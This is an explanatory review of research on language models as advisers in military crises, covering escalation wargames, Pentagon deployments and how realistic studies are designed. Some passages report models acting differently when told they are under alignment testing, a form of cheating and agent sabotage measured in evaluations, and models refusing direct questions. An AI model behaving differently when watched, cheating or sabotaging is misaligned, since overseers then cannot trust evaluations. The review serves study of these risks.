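# Designing realistic studies of language models as advisers in crisis decision-making

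## What has been tested so far, and how military staffs use language models

Armed forces have begun to use language models to help officers follow a crisis and plan a response. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text one fragment at a time, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Over the past three years, researchers have tested language models in simulated military crises, mostly by having the models make the decisions. In a real headquarters, officers make the decisions and use the model as an aid, so the experimental results may not apply directly there.

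Many of the experiments follow the format of a wargame, a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. The organisers write a scenario and brief the players. They may also introduce new information or events, called injects, during the game. An adjudicator, which can be a person, a set of rules or a program, determines the results of the players' moves. Researchers who run these games with language models mainly look for escalation, meaning a move that raises the intensity of a conflict or widens its scope.

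### From incoming report to commander's decision

No commander can absorb all the information that bears on a decision, so armies give commanders a staff of officers who gather information, prepare options and coordinate plans (Richards and Arrington, *The Machine Staff*, 2026). The staff works in sections, such as intelligence or logistics. Each section keeps a running estimate, which is its constantly updated judgement of the situation in its own field and what that means for the commander. *The Machine Staff* calls the running estimate the basic unit of staff work. The staff uses these estimates to develop courses of action, which are candidate plans it presents to the commander.

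An invented case shows how staff sections work together. Three supply ships are due to pass through a strait at dawn. At two in the morning, a patrol aircraft reports a group of fast boats leaving a harbour on the far shore. The intelligence section checks the report against radar tracks and the previous day's satellite images. It changes its estimate because, although boats have left that harbour four times this month, they have never left at night or in such numbers. The operations section works out which escorts could reach the convoy in time. The logistics section finds that the ships have enough fuel to wait nine hours at most.

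The planners then draft three courses of action. The convoy can hold outside the strait, go through with a closer escort, or go through as planned with a helicopter overhead. They compare each plan's risk to the ships, the delay it would cause, and how the other side might interpret it. The commander hears a ten-minute briefing, asks why intelligence has ruled out fishing boats, and picks the closer escort. The staff writes the order. Within the hour another report comes in and the estimates change again.

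A language model could be used at almost any point in this chain. It could condense the night's reports, redraft the intelligence estimate, propose a fourth course of action or write the order. In each of these roles it is a model adviser, which gives information, options or recommendations to the people who make the decision. It could still have a large influence, because a commander cannot choose a plan that nobody drafted and has little reason to question a count of boats that looks settled. The unaided process also has room for improvement, since commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, according to an Army finding cited by Richards and Arrington. Both expect models to save the most labour in combining intelligence and keeping running estimates, though Air Force trials have also used an AI system to draft courses of action.

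### Crises in which models decide

In a model-only simulation, language models make every decision. In an early and much-cited example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Most of the models escalated. According to a summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models in that experiment are now several generations old, and later researchers have mostly built on its design.

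*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much stronger models and a richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved simultaneously. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next step, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It chose the action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described only in words, with no numbers to show which were more escalatory. To mimic accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a harsher one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

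No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Under pressure, they at most reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. It is disputed how much such games prove about real crises, but one of Payne's results shows the risk of testing models in a single setting. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. Anyone who had run only the games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 passive. The size of these changes is uncertain because those two models met only three times under each condition.

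Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI, used short scenarios instead of a running game, which let them collect far more data. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping others from acquiring them. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's place and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

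In the escalation scenarios, a model picked one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or use of nuclear force. Two Chinese models were at the extremes on the nuclear options. ERNIE chose one of them in 8 per cent of its answers and GLM in 23 per cent, though nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58 per cent, so a single ranking from least to most aggressive would not show both tendencies.

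The answers also varied with things that a planner might not think to check. Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when the acting state was North Korea. Different states might sensibly act differently, and Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether this pattern is a fault. The inconsistency between runs is harder to excuse, as all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options on each run, so that figure reflects both chance and any effect of an option's position, but a staff officer who put the same question to the model twice would face both as well.

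This experiment comes closest to advice of the model-only experiments, because in each prompt the researchers ask the model to recommend a course of action to a state. It is still some way from real advice, because the researchers had already written the options, which a staff might well want the model to write, and nobody received the recommendation. Jensen and colleagues state that the format does not try to reproduce how people use language models.

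### People and models in the same crisis

Two experiments have put human players and language models through the same scenario. In the larger one, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with national security backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government, and sorted them into 48 teams. The teams played members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president on security, during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faces many small vessels from China's maritime militia. The president wants the team to protect American service members first, then limit damage to the ships, then avoid escalation.

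The game had two moves. In the first, the team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The team then had to plan for a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were. There were 21 possible actions across both moves.

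To compare language models with the human teams, Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams. A single model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote out the players' discussion, and then stated what the team chose. They ran each set-up for 80 games. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically detectable difference from the human teams on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. The newer models did worse by this measure, although failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing a match.

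The differences that did appear were not all in the same direction. All the simulated teams were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. The simulated discussions were poor. The players hardly disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is strong evidence against using those models in place of a human team, but much weaker evidence about how useful they would be to a human team, which would bring its own disagreements.

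*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and less expert participants. Groups of MBA students in the United States had played four simulations as part of their courses, on the Middle East; the United States, China and Taiwan; the Arctic; and a wildfire. Each group represented a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, then received the same reading and menus.

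In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire exercise did not have, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Picking at random from menus of three to six options would give between 17 and 33 per cent, so the models matched the students about as often as chance would. The second-round figures are rough because they cover only 45 decisions. Agreement also does not measure who chose better, and nobody graded the students' choices.

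All six models also chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, while their written reasons emphasized stability, cooperation and reducing risk. This finding bears more directly on advice, because someone who receives a model's recommendation also reads its reasons, and soothing reasons for a harsher action could mislead a tired officer. Comparing menu choices cannot show whether this happens.

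### What armed forces do with the models

The best-documented military uses are American. The most widespread is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff of the US defence department, now officially the Department of War, access to commercial language models for routine, unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 and had 1.5 million users within six months, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Military versions of ChatGPT and Grok became available on the platform on 31 August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It may handle sensitive but unclassified material, so staff can't use it with most of the information they would need during a war.

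Anonymous officials interviewed for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described very uneven use. One had told subordinates to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained that the platform offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox, and that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems.

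Agent Network is much closer to combat. An agent here is a program that carries out a multi-step task for a user without needing a new instruction at each step. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The system does not select or strike targets by itself. The department developed it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, building on technology from the software company Palantir. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) covered the launch in June and noted continuing concern about how to govern such agents.

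It is hard to establish how much commanders now use Agent Network, and most of what outsiders know about the system still comes from the launch announcement. It is one of the department's "pace-setting projects", which were due to give their first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed that deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August. The office in charge was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, but existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

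The Iran war of 2026 is the only large case of wartime use on the public record. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. Kane and Chaudhry say that the command used the two together to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although many people must have shared the work of checking them. Scientific American describes a more modest role for Claude, saying that it summarises information and cannot fire a weapon. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different jobs for the human. An officer given a summary still has to work out what to do, while one given a ranked list of targets mainly has to approve or reject them.

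The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven. In February the administration designated Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026) reports that the armed forces kept using Claude in the war after that. In March the Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin the switch to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, had told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok, as Vincent reports.

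In early October a BBC report, which ran in Spanish as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said the Pentagon was ending its use of Anthropic's tools. Later that month Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they link to about trouble removing Claude date from March. Michael's account is more recent and comes from the official in charge of the change. Either way, officers on Maven had to learn to use a new adviser within months of a war.

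In all the public accounts, a person receives what these systems produce, whether that is a summary, a draft plan, or a list of options or targets. The experiments instead record what a model picks when it makes the choice itself. Even Lamparth and colleagues, who had 48 teams of experts, kept people and models in separate games, and no team had a model to consult. These experiments therefore measure how often GLM threatens nuclear force and how often Gemini agrees with a group of students, but not how often an officer who reads a model's recommendation follows it, or whether the officer would have done better without it.

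## What makes a study realistic

Deployment realism is how closely a study reproduces the features of real use that affect the result being studied. Which features matter depends on the result. A researcher who wants to know whether tired officers accept a model's draft without checking it needs tired officers, drafts of ordinary quality and other work competing for the officers' attention. Adding uniforms and a map table would probably not change the result. A researcher studying how often a model garbles ship names when it summarizes a night's reports needs real reports but no officers.

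### Realism and validity

Realism alone does not make a study sound. Suppose some staffs handle the convoy crisis with a model adviser and others without one, and the assisted staffs send the ships through the strait more often.

Internal validity is about whether the model caused that difference. If the organisers let each staff decide whether to use the model, the bolder officers may have chosen it, and they might have sent the ships through anyway. Assigning the model to staffs at random removes this problem.

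A measure has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, if researchers count every ship transit as escalation, a quiet passage with a distant escort scores the same as one with guns trained on fast boats.

A study has external validity if its results carry over to other officers, crises and models. Deployment realism makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Results from a realistic study of one naval staff may not apply well to an army headquarters, and an artificial study can carry over well if what it leaves out doesn't affect the results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on how AI models behave under test, uses the term "ecological validity" for how closely a test setting resembles deployment, which is nearly the same as deployment realism.

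It is easier to buy a realistic setting than any of these features. A defence college might build a replica operations room with wall screens and recorded radio traffic, recruit two retired admirals, give their team a model and run the convoy crisis for three days. If the team sends the ships through and loses one, nobody can tell whether the model affected the outcome, because no team played without it. Another study might put 60 teams of three serving officers in ordinary classrooms, each team with a laptop, the same folder of reports and 40 minutes. Half the teams, chosen at random, get the model. If 21 of the 30 teams with the model send the ships through, compared with 12 of the 30 without it, the study has evidence that the model affected the decision. The size of the effect may be wrong, because a classroom lacks the noise and fear of a real crisis.

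In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, examined wargames whose designers claim to work like experimenters. They found that most had too few control baselines and had not adequately tested whether chance could explain their results, and they attribute much of this to limited resources. They also note that human players tend to act more readily in a game than they would in reality, a problem that more realistic scenery would not fix.

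Researchers can sometimes check a study's realism by testing whether its results predict what happens in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took ordinary ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after the newer model's release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time. A set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had selected because they had provoked misbehaviour before, predicted it 54 per cent of the time. Real users had also written those prompts, but the set as a whole did not resemble ordinary use.

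One form of cheating was 21 times as common after release as the replays had predicted, mainly because the test environment differed from the live one. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replays were on average no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

Like the difficult prompts, most crisis experiments put a model at the edge of war, where a model advising a staff would spend little of its time. They can show how a model behaves in that situation, but they are a poor guide to how often it would behave that way in actual use. The difference between test results and actual use can be large. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which a more realistic environment and fewer nudges to misbehave together reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

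### From simulated escalation to a real crisis

Experiments in which models escalate have led many people to worry that model advisers would make real crises more dangerous. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Models escalate in simulated crises.
2. Armed forces configure their systems much as the researchers configured theirs.
3. Staffs pass the escalatory advice on to their commanders.
4. Commanders act on it.

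A model's effect on decisions depends heavily on the later steps. Suppose a model recommends a strike in 20 crises out of 100. The staff passes 10 of those recommendations to the commander, who orders a strike in five cases. If the same officers would have ordered four of those strikes without any model, the model has added one. A model-only simulation would produce only the first figure, 20. The model could also do harm that this calculation leaves out, for example by failing to mention a peaceful option that the staff would otherwise have thought of.

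### Do models escalate in simulations?

Language models often escalate in simulated crises. Rivera's team saw this in most of their models, and Payne reports the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. League and Dawson expected the same when they put AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations whose long and bitter border dispute had become a military crisis. Over several turns, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.

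In the first two versions, the players set their own agendas. In the third, Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation in these games may come from the objectives the designers set rather than from a disposition in the model. However, they ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that this cannot resolve the question.

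In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) had blamed the training text for models' tendency to escalate. Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Reddie studies wargaming at the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and that far fewer authors have written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in closed meetings, which the training text doesn't cover. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie offer no experiment to support it. It is also compatible with League and Dawson's idea, since an explicit goal might prompt a model to draw on the writing about coercion.

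League and Dawson name two differences between their game and Payne's: their players had no specified goals at first and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The difference in goals is not clear-cut, because Payne's code does not state an ultimate goal either. A model could easily infer its goal, though, since the code casts one side as the aggressor and ends the game when either side gains enough territory. In at least one scenario, the instructions also warned that the opportunity might not come again.

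Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of menus by rerunning a sample of their nuclear scenarios with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all four of the study's subject areas, models proposed 40 alternatives. In 28 cases, at least one of two expert reviewers matched the alternative to the answer that the same model had usually chosen from the menu. This suggests that a menu hides some conditions and combinations but does not create most of the aggression. However, the test covered only single decisions, and a menu might matter more over 20 turns.

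League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate the effect of how the model chooses its moves from the effect of who sets its goals. It would use one scenario and one pinned model, a version the vendor cannot change during the study. The model would choose moves from a menu in half the games and write its own in the other half. Within each half, it would either set its own goals or receive them. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

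Even strong evidence for their hypothesis would be only partly reassuring, because a real headquarters has objectives too. Real orders usually also set limits, like the president's request to avoid escalation in the Taiwan game that Lamparth's team ran. A researcher who tells a model only to win leaves out these limits. The situation also affects how much models escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, a condition involving coercion made all eight models more escalatory, some much more than others.

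### Do armed forces configure their models the same way?

A deployed model comes with standing instructions, settings, documents and connections to other software. Jensen and colleagues warn that any of these may make it behave differently from the plain models they tested. In several experiments, small changes to a model's setup were enough to change its behavior.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether users without technical training could reduce escalation. They rebuilt the game Rivera's team designed, in which nations choose from 27 kinds of action, and had a small open model, Mistral-7B, play every nation. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They either varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, or added fewer than 50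 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. They ran each version ten times.

| Change to the model's set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

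With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that an escalation rate depends on both the model and its set-up, so the rates from earlier experiments may not transfer to a carefully configured system. But an officer who asks for bold options might raise the rate as easily as a de-escalation instruction lowers it.

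The experiment has other gaps, most of which Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. They used one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that conceded everything would have scored very well. They also note that escalation is sometimes the right choice. Their game had no human players, so it can't show whether staffs would use these instructions under pressure. They recommend putting human decision-makers into later versions at critical moments.

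The language in which a model reasons can matter as much as its instructions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed nation that could destroy a defenceless rival without any risk to itself. When the nation was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to the same English prompt produced a figure of 37 per cent. The effect is far from universal, since five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. However, a software team might add an instruction to reason step by step in English without considering its effect on the model's decisions.

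Touchent also had to present the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A staff officer would ask directly, so the published launch rates come from a framing that real users have little reason to adopt. In real use, the more common problem could be that a model refuses when the officer needs an answer.

Being tested may also change how models respond. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high or low chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times, then ten more times with an added opening sentence telling it that it was being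 tested for alignment with human values. There were 12,800 ratings in all.

The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average went down. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The models' apparent priorities also changed: the chance of success had the largest influence on the rating for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence for 12 of the 20 when it was included. Most of this reordering came from models giving less weight to the reasons for going to war, and the statistics don't clearly show that they gave more weight to civilians. On a scale that adjusts for the lower and narrower ratings, the influence of the chance of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79, while that of civilian casualties barely moved, from 0.81 to 0.88.

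Chupilkin lists several limits. The sentence is unusually blunt. The design also can't separate the effect of the word "tested" from that of "human values", which might work as an instruction to be humane. "High" and "low" casualties are vague, the 20 models are not a random sample, and vendors can change them without notice. The ratings don't measure intentions, so the result is not evidence that the models were deceiving anyone.

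Few crisis researchers would write a prompt that hints at a test, but a model may suspect one anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a high-stakes task can make a model suspect a test, because nobody is likely to have deployed it on such tasks yet. If a suspicious model behaves more peacefully, simulations understate the escalation that a deployed adviser would recommend. An aggressive goal or a board-game framing may make them overstate it. Nobody has measured the relative size of these errors, so the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

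### Do staffs pass the advice on, and do commanders follow it?

None of the crisis experiments described so far tested this, but evidence from civilian life shows that people can welcome advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed how much they decided to give. Although choosing how much to donate differs greatly from making a decision about a convoy, where the adviser may have facts that the commander lacks, the experiment shows that satisfaction with a model is a poor measure of its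 influence.

Staffs probably filter out extreme advice more reliably than advice that is slightly too harsh. An officer who finds a nuclear threat in a list of options for a convoy will almost certainly strike it out. An option that is only slightly harsher than it should be, with sensible reasons attached, is much more likely to reach the commander. If so, the small shifts in emphasis that experimenters rarely count are more worrying than the dramatic choices they do count, which are the least likely to get past a working staff. This is a guess, but a study with real staffs could test it.

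### Can games without people tell us about war?

Panda and Reddie think wargames between models rest on a category error. They see a wargame as a method for studying how people think under uncertainty and pressure, whereas a game between models yields data about models. Human players bring professional habits, institutional knowledge and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview, and the discussion after the game, where they explain themselves, can be as informative as their moves. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, play devil's advocate for human players and sort through hundreds of pages of notes afterwards.

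Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human players' actions and decision-making would not be enough, because people are too strange.

League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight, but they still consider such games wargames. They want to define a wargame as a way of studying how decision-makers think, human or not, because they expect many future decisions to come from teams of people and AI systems. If that happens, an analyst who leaves AI out of the game would be studying an outdated form of headquarters.

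Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. The two camps are close on the practical question of how to study advice, since Panda and Reddie want human players at the centre and League and Dawson want the AI system included. A game in which a human staff consults a model satisfies both. Panda and Reddie are clearly right that a game in which a model also plays the staff cannot replace it, because nobody knows whether people follow the model's advice.

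### What model-only studies do well

Model-only studies are still useful. Chupilkin could change one sentence and hold everything else fixed, which is nearly impossible with human teams, who remember earlier games and may be tired. Model-only studies can also run at a scale that human studies can't reach. The Greenland simulation recorded 108,427 actions, and League and Dawson estimate that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players would need months for dozens. Elbaum and Panter could test other researchers' conclusions with a small free model.

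Such studies are most useful as early warnings. A researcher can show that a model is capable of recommending a disastrous action by finding one example, and the setting need not represent ordinary use. An armed force would want to know about such a failure before any officer relied on the model. Some failures are also easy to miss unless researchers run many games. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier, apparently because the model was repeating history. In a crisis that resembled a famous one, such a model could sound well informed and still be wrong about everything that was different.

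A large number of runs does not make a result accurate, however. League and Dawson compare running one model a thousand times to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. To detect such a bias, researchers need to compare the model with something outside it, such as human play, historical cases or a game with a known mathematical solution. Payne likewise calls simulation a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning.

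*Position* (Matlin, 2026) is stricter. It argues that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that the use is safe. Until then, open-ended games should serve only to stress-test models that might influence decisions. Dividing the work this way seems reasonable, because cheap simulations can find the prompts, languages and goals that change a model's advice most, and researchers can then use their scarce time with human staffs to study those.

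### How much research there is

Very little published work tests AI in settings like these. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 for research that evaluates or governs AI systems in foreign policy, in which they include military decisions. They searched titles and abstracts for key terms, had GPT-5.5 classify 1,370 of the records and checked the most relevant ones by hand. Of the twelve papers left, only five concern real-world statecraft, including the experiments by Rivera's and Lamparth's teams. The other seven test AI systems in strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

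Pozniak and Sania find four weaknesses in this and related work:

- Researchers simplify the setting so much that it no longer resembles real diplomacy, for instance by reducing success to a price or an open negotiation to a multiple-choice question.
- They have no common public datasets drawn from real diplomatic work, because states guard the records that would be most useful.
- They rarely assess the personal side, such as building trust or handling emotion, though negotiations often depend on it.
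- They define success in so many ways that their results don't add up to a body of knowledge.

The screen probably makes the field look emptier than it is. Most of the records are general AI research that wouldn't be expected to mention foreign policy, so the count of twelve papers is more informative than the tiny percentage. All twelve appeared at academic conferences, and the list omits Payne's experiment and Elbaum and Panter's, although both were public before the cut-off. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 records that their search had rejected and found none that belonged on the list. But they could screen only public research, and they acknowledge that governments and vendors may have carried out classified evaluations.

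## The model as adviser: its role and how far people rely on it

In several military wargames that look like tests of a language model's advice, the model had a role other than adviser. The most careful experiment on whether future officers follow a machine's advice did not use a language model.

### Five jobs for a model in a wargame

In the convoy crisis, a model adviser might advise the staff that the ships have enough fuel to wait outside the strait until late morning. A model in the decision-maker's role would order the ships to wait. A model adversary would play the country that sent out the fast boats, and a model adjudicator would rule on whether the boats got close enough to fire. A model scenario writer would invent the strait, the ships and the boats before the game began.

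A model adviser differs from models in other roles because people can reject its output before it affects the game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests models in a military crisis simulation, distinguishes chatbots that advise people, systems that suggest courses of action but can't carry them out, and agents that act on their own authority. The first two count as advisers because a person still makes the decision.

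Military organisations are also trying out language models in the other roles. A few seminars at the US Army War College have used them to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026), and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory uses them to generate scenarios, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). NATO has used AI on a small scale to help organise a major exercise, as Magnuson (2026) reported.

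The choice of adjudicator can affect whether a model's advice appears to succeed in a wargame. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that earlier attempts to automate wargames mostly limited players to a list of moves. A language model can rule on any move that players describe in words, which is necessary if a staff is to have real freedom to plan. But if the same model advises the staff and rules on the results, its advice may succeed only because the rulings rest on the same assumptions. A human adjudicator avoids this problem, unless that person relies on the same model. ITEC's *Artificial Intelligence integration into strategic wargames in NATO HQ SACT* (2025), the outline of a conference talk, lists support for human adjudicators as a separate use from support for players.

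### Four games that are hard to classify

A 2023 game at George Mason University in Virginia used GPT-4 as a substitute for human players rather than as their adviser. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two versions of the Deputies Committee of the US National Security Council handling the same crisis, in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block the ships sent to help. People made up one committee, and GPT-4 played every member of the other. A human team played China and responded to each committee separately.

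The human committee threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted shipping through the strait. GPT-4 favoured high-level diplomacy and tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups held by Taiwan. This is only weak evidence that caution invites attack, because each committee played once, Americans played China, and the China team was not fully separated from the human committee's discussions.

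GPT-4's output was written as recommendations, but China responded to them directly and nobody could reject them, so GPT-4 was in effect a decision-maker. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if a staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. These comments are the closest thing to evidence about advice, and they are a good reason to try a model as an adviser. They don't show how many of the ideas the players would have adopted during the game, when they also had to prepare for China's next move.

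*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which the same institute had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. ChatGPT clearly affected what the attachés did. For example, it invented a legal framework to justify the Russian presence, and they argued about how to respond. But they were reacting to an opponent, so the game couldn't show whether they would have trusted ChatGPT as a colleague.

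One of ChatGPT's mistakes shows why the model's role matters. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out during the game that the convention does not provide for such zones. A false legal claim is believable from an adversary, but in a legal summary for a commander it would be an error that somebody had to catch.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a trial in which AI adjudicated, assisted players, ran a faction and wrote scenarios. When AI played a whole game alone, it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. When people joined in, it was good at teaching but less accurate at carrying things out. It improved after the organisers gave it the rules in a more structured format. Much of its help for players seems to have been explaining the rules and interpreting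 what players meant, which helps people play a game rather than handle a crisis. The centre published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how well the AI did at each job.

A NATO-affiliated game in Slovenia in September 2025 used a model as an adviser. According to the Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI*, participants played a historical scenario once without a chatbot and once with one, then repeated both games with mountain infantry in place of standard units. The chatbot helped them digest information, explore courses of action and word their decisions. The centre says AI support significantly improved the outcomes, but gives no figures. If the unassisted game came first each time, as the description suggests, practice alone could explain the improvement, because the players knew the scenario better by the time they had the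 chatbot.

### Kinds of advice

Political scientists describe human advisers as supplying information, helping leaders work out what kind of situation they face, and recommending a policy (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*). A staff can give a language model narrower tasks, and each can change a decision in a different way.

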